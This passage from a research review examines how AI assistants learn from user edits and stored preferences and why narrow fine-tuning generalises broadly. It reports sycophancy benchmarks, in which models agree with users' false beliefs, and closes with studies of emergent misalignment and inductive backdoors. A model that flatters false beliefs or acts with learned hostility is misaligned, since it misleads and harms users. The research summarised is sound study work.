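*L*_DPO = −E log σ( β log [π(*y⁺*|*x*) / π₀(*y⁺*|*x*)] − β log [π(*y⁻*|*x*) / π₀(*y⁻*|*x*)] )

Here π₀ is the original model, π is the model in training, E is an average over the pairs, and β controls how close π must stay to π₀. The formula resembles the one for reward models in the first section, but it replaces the score *r* with the change in an answer's probability since training began. The loss falls when training raises the probability of *y⁺* more than that of *y⁻*.

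The other two terms hold the model in place. For prompts outside the scope, *y* is the answer the original model gave, and

*L*_SFT = −E log π(*y*|*x*)

grows when that answer becomes less probable. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much this matters. The researchers chose 0.2 for λ₁ and found that both weights had to be above zero. Raising λ₂ beyond 0.1 sharply reduced the wanted change and barely reduced the unwanted change, probably because near-scope prompts are so similar to in-scope ones that protecting the old answers to one protects the old answers to the other.

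Training on the first term alone gave the worst result in the table. A company does something similar if it collects pairs of drafts and edits but includes nothing to show where behaviour should stay the same.

A model that ignored the feedback would score 0 on both measures and 0.5 overall, so putting the feedback in the prompt is only a little better than ignoring it, and training on in-scope pairs alone is worse than ignoring it. The overall score also weights both errors equally. In the previous section's example, wrongly shortening a report was five times as bad as wrongly leaving it long. With that weighting, and as many requests inside the scope as outside it, ignoring the feedback would score better than every method in the table. C3PO is better than ignoring the feedback only if an unwanted change is less than about 3.75 times as bad as a missed one (0.563 / 0.150). For the plain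 prompt, the limit is about 1.35.

These ratios are rough. *S*_out ignores the sign, so it counts random variation between two answers as change, and part of C3PO's 0.150 may be noise. GPT-4 also wrote half of the feedback and all of the in-scope and near-scope prompts, and it graded most of the answers, so its interpretation of where a piece of feedback applies affected every stage.

A larger model might have done much better with the plain prompt, since scores in *CUPID* rose with model size and with reasoning. The experiment is good evidence that explicitly stating when feedback applies does not guarantee that a model will refrain from applying it elsewhere. It is weaker evidence that training works better than prompting in the models people use now.

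### Training on a log of edits

C3PO needs examples already labelled with their scope. A company with a record of its users' edits has far more examples, but they are unlabelled. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) analysed three ways to use such a record. A developer can train the model to reproduce the edited texts, to prefer each edited text to its draft, or to avoid the kinds of drafts that needed a lot of editing.

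The trade-offs depend on how thoroughly people edit. If a model learns to reproduce edited texts, its remaining error has a part that more data cannot remove. In simplified form, the bound on that part is proportional to

(1 − γ) · *D*(π₀, π\*),

where γ is the lowest probability that a user's edit produces the ideal text, and *D* is the distance between the original model π₀ and the ideal one π\*. Users who always finish the job have a γ of 1, and the term vanishes. Users who fix one thing and move on leave flaws in the text, and the model learns those flaws. Training on preferences avoids this, because an edited text only has to be better than its draft. It requires instead that the record cover the kinds of answers the trained model might later give.

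The experiments used the PRELUDE tasks, with Llama 3.1 8B as the assistant and a larger open model simulating the user. For summaries, the untrained assistant needed 0.95 tokens of editing per token of draft. Learning to reproduce edits lowered this to 0.54 when the simulated users had edited thoroughly, but only to 0.93 when each edit addressed only some of their preferences. Learning from pairs gave 0.83 with the partial edits and 1.08 with the thorough ones, worse than no training. The 1.08 may not be due to scope, since models trained on pairs tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit. Combining both objectives worked far better for summaries, at 0.21 and 0.36, but not consistently for emails.

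The combined model still made errors in both directions. It summarised a text on drug development as questions and answers, although the user wanted emojis and foreshadowing. It also summarised another text in ordinary prose when the user did want questions and answers.

The theory assumes that *x*, the material the model receives, is enough to determine what the user wants. That isn't true in the channel example. Suppose employees type "write a product update" for both the channel and the newsletter, 30% of the time for the channel, and shorten only the channel posts. If nothing in *x* shows which one the update is for, a model trained to reproduce the edited texts will at best write a short update 30% of the time, whichever one the user needs. Misra and colleagues allow *x* to include data from the application, so a product could solve this particular case by recording the channel's name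 there.

In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) examined 30,000 patient visits for which an AI product had drafted the medical notes. They estimate that more than 45% of the notes that clinicians edited contain at least one addition that the model's input did not support. A clinician may have added information from a test result, or from talking to the patient after the recording ended.

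To test the effect of training on such edits, the researchers built a public substitute dataset from hospital records, in which GPT-5.5 edited drafts to match what clinicians had written. They then trained three small models on the edited versions. After training, the models' summaries shared more medical content with the clinicians' summaries but also contained more claims that the records did not support. Qwen-2.5-7B's accuracy score fell from 3.39 to 1.94 on a five-point scale. The models had learned to include the kind of detail that clinicians add, even when they did not have the facts.

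Undoing the unsupported edits before training prevented most of this damage. Nurse practitioners compared summaries for ten patients and, in eight cases, found the untrained models' summaries better supported than those of models trained on raw edits. Models trained on the filtered edits did as well as or better than the untrained models in nine cases. For a company that logs edits to channel posts, a similar filter would drop cuts that nothing in the input explains, but it would also drop some that reflect a lasting preference.

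### Corrections from real people

In PRELUDE, *CUPID*, and the experiments of Misra and colleagues, the user is a language model with a preference written into its instructions. It always edits for that preference, and never shortens a draft to fit a form or accepts a bad one because a meeting is about to start. These experiments can show a lasting preference spreading from one kind of document to another, but they include no corrections that the user meant for one occasion only.

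Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, ran a simplified version of PRELUDE with GPT-4o as the user and then with people. Both edited summaries of Wikipedia articles to suit a given audience, such as young children or busy managers. With the simulated user, the next summary needed clearly less editing after one edited example, and further examples brought no additional improvement. With people, showing the assistant their past edits brought no significant improvement. Keeping a running list of inferred preferences seemed to help, but the researchers distrust that result because all eight people in the group appeared to have simply cut out sentences.

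People's versions of the summaries for children averaged 88 tokens, against 157 for GPT-4o's. Cutting is the quickest way to edit, and cuts made to save time look the same as cuts made by someone who likes short texts. A record of real edits may therefore overstate how much users like short texts.

In this experiment, though, the cuts had too little effect on later summaries. GPT-4o noted that "the user shortened the summary significantly" but recorded no lengths, and the next summaries were no shorter. In Cahyono's experiments, the note "Prefers short, simple answers" stated a preference, and it shortened answers drastically. Whether a cut affects later answers may depend partly on whether the assistant records it as something the user did or as something the user prefers.

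The study is small, with 30 people in three groups. The researchers excluded 34 others who had finished the task, 18 for being too quick and 16 for not changing the first summary. Some of those 16 may have accepted a poor draft. Each person wrote for only one audience, so the experiment could not test whether a preference learned for one audience spread to another. *TellOnce* is closer to everyday use because its corrections come from real coding sessions.

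*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) collected complaints and corrections from real conversations with chatbots. A model judged that 47.9% of them should apply to everyone who asks the same question, and a human reviewer agreed with 86% of a sample of its verdicts. The rest include cases like a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later adds that it should be vegan. Training every user's assistant on that correction would be a mistake, but it may well hold for every recipe this user requests. A correction can therefore apply to few people but many tasks. The cut to 240 characters could be the reverse, since everyone who posts to the channel faces the same limit.

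The same study suggests that a model judging whether feedback improved an answer may miss the improvement if it hasn't seen the feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had models revise faulty answers with and without the user's feedback. Feedback raised the share of real complaints that the revision resolved from 70% to 89% for a strong model and from 26% to 53% for a small one. Another model then compared the two revisions without seeing the feedback. When only the revision made with feedback had solved the problem, this judge chose it 34% of the time for the strong model and 54% for the small one. Those two figures are uncertain because the automatic test of whether a revision had solved a real complaint agreed only weakly with human annotators. The graders in *CUPID* and in the experiments of Stephan and colleagues are less prone to this problem because they saw the preference or the feedback.

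People also find it hard to judge scope from an edit. Jeong and colleagues asked three nurse practitioners whether each of 25 edits would improve notes in general or reflected one clinician's habits. All three agreed on 16, and GPT-5.5 matched the majority on only 13 of the 25. When the researchers also removed the edits GPT-5.5 had labelled as personal, two of the three trained models lost some of the improvement they had gained from the rest. Some of those edits were probably useful to everyone, so a filter meant to prevent overgeneralisation caused some undergeneralisation.

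## Benchmarks of remembered preferences applied where they do not fit

Once a correction is saved as a note in memory, the assistant has to decide for each new request whether to follow it. In 2026 several research groups built benchmarks for this decision. Each benchmark puts preferences into a model's input, gives the model a task, and measures how often it follows a preference that does not fit the task.

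A preference is *relevant* if it concerns the topic of a request, but *applicable* only if it should also guide the answer. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who likes music with a strong rhythm and asks for audio to help them sleep. The preference is relevant but not applicable, because music with a strong rhythm would keep the user awake. The note "Prefers short replies" is relevant to everything an assistant writes, so a filter that removes only off-topic notes would keep it even when the task is an incident report that needs detail.

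### Ignore, support or dominate

RPEval, a benchmark by Feng and colleagues, has three labels for how a preference should affect an answer: *dominate*, *support* (add something useful but optional), and *ignore* (the preference has no place in the answer).

When a preference should have been ignored, people chose "ignore" 86% of the time. Four models did so between 6% and 38% of the time, with GPT-5 at 12%, although the prompt told them to judge whether the preference applied. When a preference should have dominated, GPT-5 was right 82% of the time and GPT-4.1 96%, so these two models mostly erred towards using whatever preference was in the input. The task was much harder when a request came with several preferences. People labelled every preference correctly for 73% of such requests, and no model did so for more than 6%.

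Feng and colleagues conclude that more capable models are worse at ignoring preferences, but their figures only partly support this. GPT-5 did worse than DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1, but the smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, did worst when there was only one preference to judge.

In written answers, the researchers looked for five kinds of error:

- a *filter bubble*, where the answer covers only what the preference allows although general suggestions would also suit the user
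- redundant information, where the answer gives both personal and general suggestions and the user needs only one kind
- under-personalisation, where the answer leaves out a preference that matters
- low feasibility, where the suggestions are impractical, like the rhythmic music at bedtime
- verbosity, such as repeating the preference back to the user.

The first two were very common and under-personalisation was rare. An incident report cut to three lines is closest to a filter bubble, because a preference that should have had no effect determined the whole text.

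### What changes when an assistant has a memory

In *OP-Bench*, Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) compared the same models with and without memory. They used long conversations involving 20 users to build 1,700 test cases for three failures. *Irrelevance* means bringing personal details into an answer that does not need them. *Repetition* means giving nearly the same answer to different questions. *Sycophancy* means agreeing with a user's factual mistakes, false memories or one-sided moral views.

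Six models each ran without a memory and with four different memory systems. Every model scored lower with each memory system than without one, by 26.2% to 61.1%. Part of that drop is unavoidable, since a model that has no information about the user cannot bring up personal details. The repetition score also measures only how similar the answers are, so a model loses points even when the same preference is relevant to several related questions.

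Of the memory systems compared, plain retrieval, which looks up past passages similar to the question, usually did the least harm. Systems that summarise the user or build a profile tended to do more harm. With GPT-4o-mini, retrieval lowered the overall score by 33%, and the two most elaborate systems, MemU and MEMOS, lowered it by about 50%. On questions unrelated to the user's interests, the same model scored 99.9 out of 100 without memory, 77.6 with retrieval and 38.0 with MemU.

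Better recall does not explain the whole difference. A third system, Mem0, over-personalised more than retrieval did, although it scored only 6 on a separate test of remembering facts about the user, compared with 49 for retrieval and 78 for MEMOS. Hu and colleagues point instead to their findings that the memory systems returned entries even when none was relevant, and that the models gave the memory more than twice as much attention as the question, after adjustment for length.

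*PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) found a less consistent pattern in newer models. The researchers built profiles of 200 simulated users from more than a million anonymised social-media interactions, and used GPT-5.5 to fill in the personalities and messages. Models read either a user's full history or a short written memory distilled from it. On general questions that needed no personalisation, switching from the full history to the written memory lowered GPT-5.5's score from 85.2 to 77.9 but raised Gemini 3.5 Flash's from 75.1 to 78.0. In situations where personal details would be awkward, GPT-5.5's score fell from 78.5 to 73.2 and Gemini's rose from 59.7 to 70.7. Whether summarising makes the problem worse depends on the model.

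*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) focuses on preferences and facts that leak from one part of a user's life into another. It has 200 cases of such leakage, 200 of sycophancy towards beliefs stored in memory, and 100 in which the assistant should use what it remembers. The median failure rates across 18 models were 53% for leakage, 97.8% for sycophancy and 16.5% for the cases where memory was useful. When the researchers replaced the memories with random ones from other cases, failures fell to between a half and a twelfth of the original rate, so the combination of memory and question matters.

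Those failure rates are much higher than a user would see. The researchers searched for combinations that made models fail, then kept those that also made other models fail. They also counted a leakage or sycophancy case as failed if any of three answers failed. For a model with a leakage rate of 53%, the rate for a single answer could be from 22% to 53%, depending on how often the three answers fail together.

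Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Opus 4.5 had almost the same leakage rate, at 17.5% and 18.0%, but Llama failed to use helpful memories properly in 55% of cases and Claude in only 2%. An assistant can therefore hold back unsuitable memories and still use suitable ones. Pulipaka and colleagues also tried a filter that passed on only memories similar to the question. Its strictest setting removed leakage completely but caused severe undergeneralisation, with failures to use helpful memories rising from 20% to 97%.

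### Personal style in formal letters

Many corrections, such as the cut to 240 characters, concern the form of a text. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tests preferences about form in messages that a model writes to someone else on the user's behalf. It combines 10 user profiles with 39 pairings of recipient and task, such as asking a court clerk for special arrangements at a hearing or resolving a discrepancy with a tax official. Each profile has about 152 entries, of which five are preferences: a role to write in, a style, a tone, a marker such as emojis or bold type, and a nickname. For example, the model might have to write to the tax office for a user who likes bold type and jokes, using the bold type but leaving out the jokes.

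Three annotators decided which preferences suited which message, and the benchmark keeps only cases on which all three agreed. Two rates then describe a model. The *misapplication rate* is

MR = unsuitable preferences that the model applied / all unsuitable preferences,

and the *appropriate application rate* is

AAR = suitable preferences that the model applied / all suitable preferences.

A perfect model would have an MR of 0% and an AAR of 100%. The table gives results for four large models with the ordinary prompt and with one that told them to include only preferences appropriate to the task and suppress any that would violate its norms.

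| Model | MR | AAR | MR, selective prompt | AAR, selective prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.48% | 88.69% | 12.80% | 84.87% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61.15% | 87.63% | 40.68% | 84.84% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.99% | 87.93% | 14.04% | 84.75% |
| GPT-5.2 | 40.95% | 87.33% | 21.52% | 86.55% |

With the ordinary prompt, Gemini 3 Pro applied unsuitable preferences almost as often as suitable ones. In the researchers' examples of such failures, one model explained a user's rental history to a screening company in the voice of a comedian, and another presented the details of a legal dispute as a school newsletter. The preferences also lowered Gemini's average score for completing the task, from 4.86 out of 5 without preferences in memory to 3.75 with them. GPT-5.2's score hardly changed.

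Yoon and colleagues conclude that a model's use of preferences rises or falls as a whole, because models with a higher AAR tend to have a higher MR. This fits the weakest model, Mistral 7B, which has a low MR (38.49%) mainly because it applies few preferences at all. But the four models in the table have AARs within 1.4 percentage points of each other, while the highest MR is more than twice the lowest, which the conclusion doesn't explain.

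These rates can also be compared with having no memory. The benchmark has about 1.94 unsuitable preferences for every suitable one. An assistant without a memory misapplies none of them and misses every suitable one. A memory is therefore worth having only if a misapplied preference is less than

AAR / (1.94 × MR)

times as bad as a missed one. With the ordinary prompt, this limit is about 0.5 for Gemini 3 Pro and 1.1 for GPT-5.2. With the selective prompt, it rises to 3.4 and 2.1. At the five-to-one ratio used earlier for outage reports, all four models would do better with no stored preferences, even with the selective prompt.

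### The same request in two situations

In *BenchPreS*, the recipient and the task change together, so a model could do fairly well by learning that letters to officials are formal. Lu and colleagues designed *PairPref* to rule out such shortcuts. Each of its 1,227 pairs keeps the preference and the user's request the same and changes only the situation. The preference is true of the user in both situations but should guide the answer in only one. For the channel example, the preference might be "prefers short replies" and the request "write up Tuesday's outage". The two situations might then be a post for the channel and a report for the engineers who have to prevent the next outage.

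The benchmark covers 45 preferences about subjects such as food, films and daily routines. The model sees the preference in a list of 16 memories and is tested in two ways on each pair of situations, one where the preference fits and one where it doesn't. In the selection test, the model chooses from the same four replies in both situations. One reply follows the preference, two set it aside and one answers a different question. Choosing at random would get both situations right in 12.5% of pairs. In the writing test, the model writes its own replies. A pair counts as a success only if the model uses the preference where it fits, leaves it out where it doesn't, and gives a suitable reply in both situations.

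| Model | Selection: both right | Writing: both right | Writing: preference used both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.4% | 9.3% | 88.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 59.5% | 10.6% | 83.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.4% | 5.7% | 90.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | 17.9% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.9% | 18.3% | 75.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.2% | 13.5% | 81.3% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 54.1% | 12.7% | 81.2% |
| Grok 4.6 | 23.6% | 3.6% | 92.0% |

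The two tests have different scoring rules, so the first two columns are not directly comparable. But even in pairs where a model selected the right reply both times, it used the preference in both of its own answers 72% to 92% of the time.

In one pair of situations, a user who drinks only hand-poured single-origin coffee and rules out instant and chain coffee asks at a market hall counter, "What should I order?" The user's wristband has enough credit for anything on offer in the first situation, but only enough for the self-serve urn in the second. Claude Opus 5 selected the reply recommending a pour-over in the first case and the house drip coffee in the second. When it wrote its own answers, it again recommended a pour-over in the first case, but in the second it wrote "Skip the urn", suggested spending the credit on food, and told the user to walk to another shop for coffee. The judge,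 another language model, recorded a failure because the answer still followed the preference and did not work within the user's credit.

That verdict is disputable, because someone who drinks only hand-poured coffee may well want to skip the urn. Ignoring such an absolute preference could be a worse mistake than applying it. A softer preference, such as "usually likes pour-over", would make a clearer test.

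Lu and colleagues also tested how well an assistant could do by judging relevance alone. A classifier given only the preference and the request marked the preference for use in 99.4% of pairs. Because it wasn't given the situation, its verdict was the same for both situations in a pair. Nearly every preference in the benchmark is therefore on topic, and a topic filter would let almost all of them through. A second classifier was also given the situation and answered separate questions about relevance and use, which recovered much of the distinction between the two situations. It rated the preference relevant in both situations for 98.6% of pairs, but recommended using it in 87.9% of the situations where it fitted and only 25.2% of those where it didn't.

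### Why models choose better than they write

Jang, Jun and Lee offer an explanation for such gaps in *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (2026). They ran four open models of up to 31 billion parameters on *BenchPreS* and RPEval. When Gemma 4 31B only had to label each preference "apply" or "suppress", it labelled 99% of the unsuitable preferences in *BenchPreS* "suppress". When it wrote the message instead, a judge rated how strongly the text reflected those same preferences at 9.44 out of 10.

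The researchers then had the models do both tasks, first labelling the preferences and then writing. The models mostly followed their labels, but the labels became less accurate. Ministral 3 8B correctly labelled 84% of the unsuitable preferences when it only had to label them, but 19% when it also had to write.

There are two ways this could happen. A model might lose its ability to tell suitable preferences from unsuitable ones, or it might keep that ability and lower its threshold for applying them. To separate the two, Jang and colleagues read a score from the model at the moment it chose each label:

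*s* = log P(apply) − log P(suppress).

The scores of suitable and unsuitable preferences rose together and kept their order, as they would if the model's threshold had dropped. A loss of ability would have mixed them up. For Ministral 3 8B on *BenchPreS*, mentioning in the prompt that an answer would follow raised the average score by 3.0, which multiplies the odds of "apply" by about 20. Asking the model to write the fixed phrase "Task completed." after its labels raised the average by only 0.1, so the cause was the prospect of writing a personalised answer, not the prospect of a second step.

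If so, removing the shift should improve the answers. The researchers had each model label the preferences in one call, then write the message in a second call with those labels in the prompt. Gemma's score for reflecting unsuitable preferences fell from 9.44 to 1.06, while its score for following suitable ones stayed at 8.2. On the version of RPEval that states preferences explicitly, the score for reflecting unsuitable preferences fell less, from 8.30 to 5.23.

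The models in this study were also much better at labelling than those Feng and colleagues tested, recognising 74% to 81% of the unsuitable preferences in the explicit cases. They are newer, and they had only two labels to choose from. Nobody has yet run the same analysis on *PairPref* or on the largest commercial models, so the explanation remains a hypothesis for the results in the last table. If it is right, an assistant with the note "prefers short replies" could correctly say, when asked, that the note does not apply to incident reports, and still write a short one.

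### More reasoning and stricter prompts

More reasoning before the answer does not reliably help. In *BenchPreS*, turning reasoning on led the two model families that Yoon and colleagues compared to apply more suitable preferences, but also more unsuitable ones. In *PersistBench*, leakage was lower with reasoning for Kimi K2 (49.5% against 61.5%) but higher for Qwen3 235B (91.0% against 76.0%). Jang and colleagues let GPT-OSS-20B reason more and found hardly any change.

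The written reasoning suggests why. In a failed case from *BenchPreS*, the model listed the newsletter format, the sarcasm and the nickname as requirements and ticked them off one by one. In a successful case, it made a similar list but checked whether each item suited an immigration document. Extra reasoning seems to help only if the model uses it to decide whether to apply a preference, not how. The selective prompt appears to direct the reasoning towards that decision. With that prompt, the reasoning version of Qwen3 235B had a lower MR and a higher AAR than the version without reasoning, the reverse of the usual result.

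The selective prompt was very effective for some models, cutting Gemini 3 Pro's misapplication from 86.48% to 12.80% while reducing appropriate application by under 4 points. In *PairPref*, Lu and colleagues tested a similar instruction that distinguished whether a preference is true from whether it applies. It helped when models chose between replies. Claude Opus 5, for example, chose the preference-following reply in 3.6% of the wrong situations instead of 11.5%, although it also chose it less often in the right ones (67.6% instead of 76.4%). The instruction had much less effect when models wrote the replies themselves. The five models that completed that test still used the preference in both situations in 54.0% to 85.5% of pairs. GPT-6 Astra improved from 71.0% to 54.0%, while Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro got slightly worse.

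Several differences between the benchmarks could account for this. The preferences in *BenchPreS* concern form, so a model can leave out emojis or a nickname without changing what the letter is about. In *PairPref* the preference concerns the content of the recommendation, so a model that sets it aside has to find something else to recommend. A model can also tell at once from "tax official" that the letter should be formal, but it has to work out what the credit on a wristband means for a coffee order.

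The scoring also differs. *BenchPreS* counts each preference in each message separately, and its judge decides only whether the message follows that preference. *PairPref* counts a pair as using the preference both times if each answer relies on it at least implicitly. This broad criterion includes weak traces of a preference, which are probably harder to remove with a prompt than a comedian's voice.

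The starting prompts also left the models different amounts of room to improve. The ordinary prompt in *BenchPreS* encourages the use of memories by saying that they "should be considered in how a response should be constructed". The *PairPref* prompt already instructs the model to use memories when relevant and not to force them in.

Results elsewhere are mixed. In *OP-Bench*, the prompts and other methods that reduced over-personalisation most, by up to 20%, often reduced the assistant's ability to use what it remembered, by up to 8.5%. Feng and colleagues used failures from a commercial assistant to test a reminder to judge applicability. With the reminder, the share of cases the model handled entirely correctly fell from 48% to 13%. In *PersistBench*, an instruction to ignore memories by default reduced leakage but also suppressed useful memories. A prompt that asked the model to sort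 memories into directly relevant, contextually relevant and irrelevant struck a better balance.

"Prefers short replies" partly resembles the preferences in both benchmarks. It concerns form, like the preferences in *BenchPreS*, but following it can remove content, and the assistant has to infer from the task how much detail the reader needs. A line in the system prompt about applying preferences selectively is easy to try, but these results don't show that it would produce full incident reports.

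### From stated preferences to a single edit

Language models wrote most of the situations in these benchmarks, so some labels may be wrong. Two people independently judged 200 pairs from *PairPref*, and both confirmed the original labels for 180 of them. Most of the other 20 had a real contrast, but in the opposite direction to the labels. Before this check, the researchers had rewritten situations in 107 of the 200 pairs, so it does not directly cover the version that the models saw. Still, an error rate of about 10% could not explain why models used the preference in both situations in at least 71% of pairs.

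Language models also did most of the grading. The judge in *BenchPreS* agreed with a human on 88.67% of 300 outputs, and the ratings of RPEval's judge closely matched those of people. Nobody compared the judge of written answers in *PairPref* with human graders. Some indirect evidence suggests that it did not mark every answer as using a preference. When Lu and colleagues removed the memories, the six models' average scores for using preferences in the wrong situations fell from between 65 and 84 out of 100 to between 8 and 16.

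The judge may still be too quick to count a preference as used. It could mistake an answer that mentions a preference in order to set it aside for one that follows it. The grading rules of *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) address this by counting misuse only when a preference controls part of a decision outside its proper scope, not when the answer just mentions the preference or makes some allowance for it. They also describe the opposite failure, discarding a preference that is still useful. *PersEvalBench* (2026) tests whether models acting as judges can tell appropriate uses of personal information from inappropriate ones.

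In *PairPref*, Lu and colleagues also dropped pairs in which an answer offered one option for each possibility without choosing between them. Excluding these and invalid outputs removed 6% to 18% of pairs, depending on the model. But in daily use, an assistant that offers both a short version and a full one may be doing what the user needs.

Many of the preferences are extreme. Few people want to be called "Rambo" or have their insurance letters written in a humorous tone, and *BenchPreS* by design includes only cases where the right answer is clear. This could bias the results in either direction. An odd preference may attract more of the model's attention than a plain one, which would exaggerate the problem, but it is also easier to recognise as out of place, which would understate it. By contrast, a short incident report looks normal until someone needs the cause it left out. Length is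 not among the five kinds of preference in *BenchPreS*, so its figures do not show which effect would be stronger for brevity.

Most of these benchmarks supply the preference as an established fact, so the model only has to decide when to use it. This is their largest difference from the channel example, where a note inferred from a single edit may be wrong. An assistant that follows "prefers short replies" in an ordinary email would look successful in such a test, even if the user never wanted short emails. Most of the benchmarks therefore leave out the errors that models make when inferring a preference, which were frequent in the *CUPID* experiments.

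*Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) comes closer to the case of a single edit, because the assistant may not know what the user prefers. It tests whether the assistant bases an answer on an assumed preference without saying that it is assumed, as an assistant does when it sees one shortened post and then shortens everything. It also tests whether the assistant asks about something the user has already answered. The benchmark includes many wrong answers of both kinds, so an assistant cannot do well by always guessing or always asking.

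## Experiments on training: narrow feedback with wide effects

Training a model on corrections changes weights that the model uses for every task. The weights that make a channel post short also help produce an outage report. Training adjusts them to reduce a loss, which measures how improbable the desired replies are under the model, using only the prompts in the training data. If every example is a short channel post, a model that writes short posts and full reports has the same loss as one that writes everything short. The training procedure and what the model had learned before determine which behaviour results.

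### One training step

Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, derives how a training step on one example changes a model's answer to another. If the model trains on input *x*ᵤ with the desired answer *y*ᵤ, the log probabilities of its answers to a different input *x*ₒ change by about

Δ log *p*(*x*ₒ) ≈ −η *A*(*x*ₒ) *K*(*x*ₒ, *x*ᵤ) *G*(*x*ᵤ, *y*ᵤ).

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. *G* is the gap between the model's current prediction and the desired answer. *K* measures how similar the model treats the two inputs as being, and is large when the same weights affect both answers. *A* keeps the probabilities adding up to 1. In Ren's example with handwritten digits, a step that teaches a model to label one image "4" also makes it more likely to label a 9 as "4", because the two look alike, but barely changes how it labels a 0.

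A toy model shows the same effect with reply lengths. It chooses between a short reply and a long one, and represents each request by three features: a user wants something, the subject is the product, and the reply is for the channel. A channel post has all three features, an outage report has the first two, and a recipe has only the first. The model adds the weights of the features present, and the function σ from the first section turns the sum into the probability of a short reply. This probability starts at 10% for every request.

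A training step on a short channel post raises the weight of each feature in that example by η(1 − *p*), where *p* is the current probability of a short reply. With η = 1, which is much larger than values used in practice, each weight rises by 0.9. The sum therefore rises by 2.7 for the channel post, 1.8 for the outage report and 0.9 for the recipe.

| Probability of a short reply | Channel post | Outage report | Recipe |
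|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| After one step on the short post | 62% | 40% | 21% |
| After five steps on the short post | 94% | 74% | 36% |
| After five steps on the short post and a full outage report | 77% | 29% | 17% |

The training data contained no short outage reports, but after five steps the model writes 74% of its outage reports short. Adding a full report to the training data reduces this to 29%, and the figure keeps falling with further steps. The full report has little effect in the first step, when its gap is only 0.1 because the model already writes most reports at length. It has more effect once reports start getting shorter. The extra terms in the loss of C3PO, the method by Stephan and colleagues, serve the same purpose as the full report.

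Real models have no feature labelled "for the channel". *K* can also change during training, although Ren found that the ranking of similarities between digits stayed fairly stable. Whole replies are harder to analyse than single labels, so *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies the formula only to the first token of a language model's reply.

*The Illusion of Expertise* (2026) gives another reason to expect broad changes, using a derivation for models that read images and text. It splits a model's internal state into a part that is the same for every input and a part that varies. Changing the constant part lowers the loss on all examples at once, so that part grows quickly. This reduces the error, leaving little to train the part that varies. Training on short channel posts about many subjects could work this way. But all the posts also share the channel, so the derivation does not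 show whether the model will learn to be brief only on that channel or everywhere.

### Harmless behaviours that spread

Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025), in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, fine-tuned a model to give outdated names for bird species. The model then behaved as if it were living in the nineteenth century even in conversations unrelated to birds, for example by citing the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. A nineteenth-century writer would use the old names, so the training data is as consistent with learning to write as if in that period as it is with learning a rule about bird names.

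In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to mention goblins. They chose this trait because OpenAI's models had developed a habit of using creature metaphors. Each training example began with the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant". Llama 3.1 8B then mentioned goblins in 60.1% of its answers under that prompt and in 50.5% under other prompts, none of which included an instruction to mention goblins. For Qwen3 4B, the figures were 56.0% and 39.4%.

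An older case is closer to the short incident report. In *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) describe InstructBLIP, a model whose training data mixed conversations about images with questions that needed only a word or phrase in reply. When a user showed it a picture, asked whether it was unusual and requested a detailed explanation, it answered "yes". Liu and colleagues blame training prompts that did not indicate the answer's format. They also note that InstructBLIP's developers had trained only a small component between the image and language parts, which may have lacked the capacity to control length.

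In their own model, they added an instruction to answer with a single word or phrase to the training questions that had short answers. This raised the score on a test of yes/no questions from 1197.0 to 1323.8, but the score on a test of natural conversation fell slightly, from 27.7 to 26.3. These results are clearer evidence that the instruction improved short answers than that it protected long ones. *Instruction-Following Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that models lost less of their ability to follow instructions when their training data stated the output format, which adds some support for a protective effect.

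Length does not always follow the training data, though. In *Brevity is the soul of sustainability* (2025), researchers fine-tuned Phi-3-mini, a small model that writes very long answers, on answers written by people, and its answers became slightly longer. The researchers suggest that training may have disrupted the mechanism that determines when the model stops writing.

### When the spread is harmful

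*Emergent misalignment* is the harmful version of this effect. Betley, Tan and colleagues found in 2025 that models fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave hostile or dangerous answers to ordinary questions. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and did not appear when the training examples contained secure code or when the user in them asked for insecure code for teaching. The teaching examples contained the same kind of code, so the apparent reason for an answer affected what the model learned from it.

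*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports the effect in three model families and in models as small as 0.5 billion parameters. Even a rank-1 adapter, a very small set of added weights, could produce it.

Training on harmless data can also affect a model's behaviour on unrelated tasks. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 to express unpopular tastes in art, music and literature, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. The model began to give some misaligned answers to unrelated questions, which did not happen when it was trained on popular tastes. A company that trains a model on its users' unusual preferences could therefore change the model's behaviour as well as its style.

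All these experiments repeat a behaviour across a whole training set, so they resemble training on a log of edits more than training on a single correction.

### Why the broad change is easier to learn

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, asked why training on narrow data does not produce a narrow change. They found that a model could learn to give harmful answers in one domain only, but only when training added a penalty for changing its answers in other domains. Compared with this narrow solution, the general one, in which the harmful behaviour spreads across domains, reached a lower training loss and was more stable, since small random changes to it raised the loss less. It also had more influence on the model's predictions for ordinary text of the kind used in its original training.

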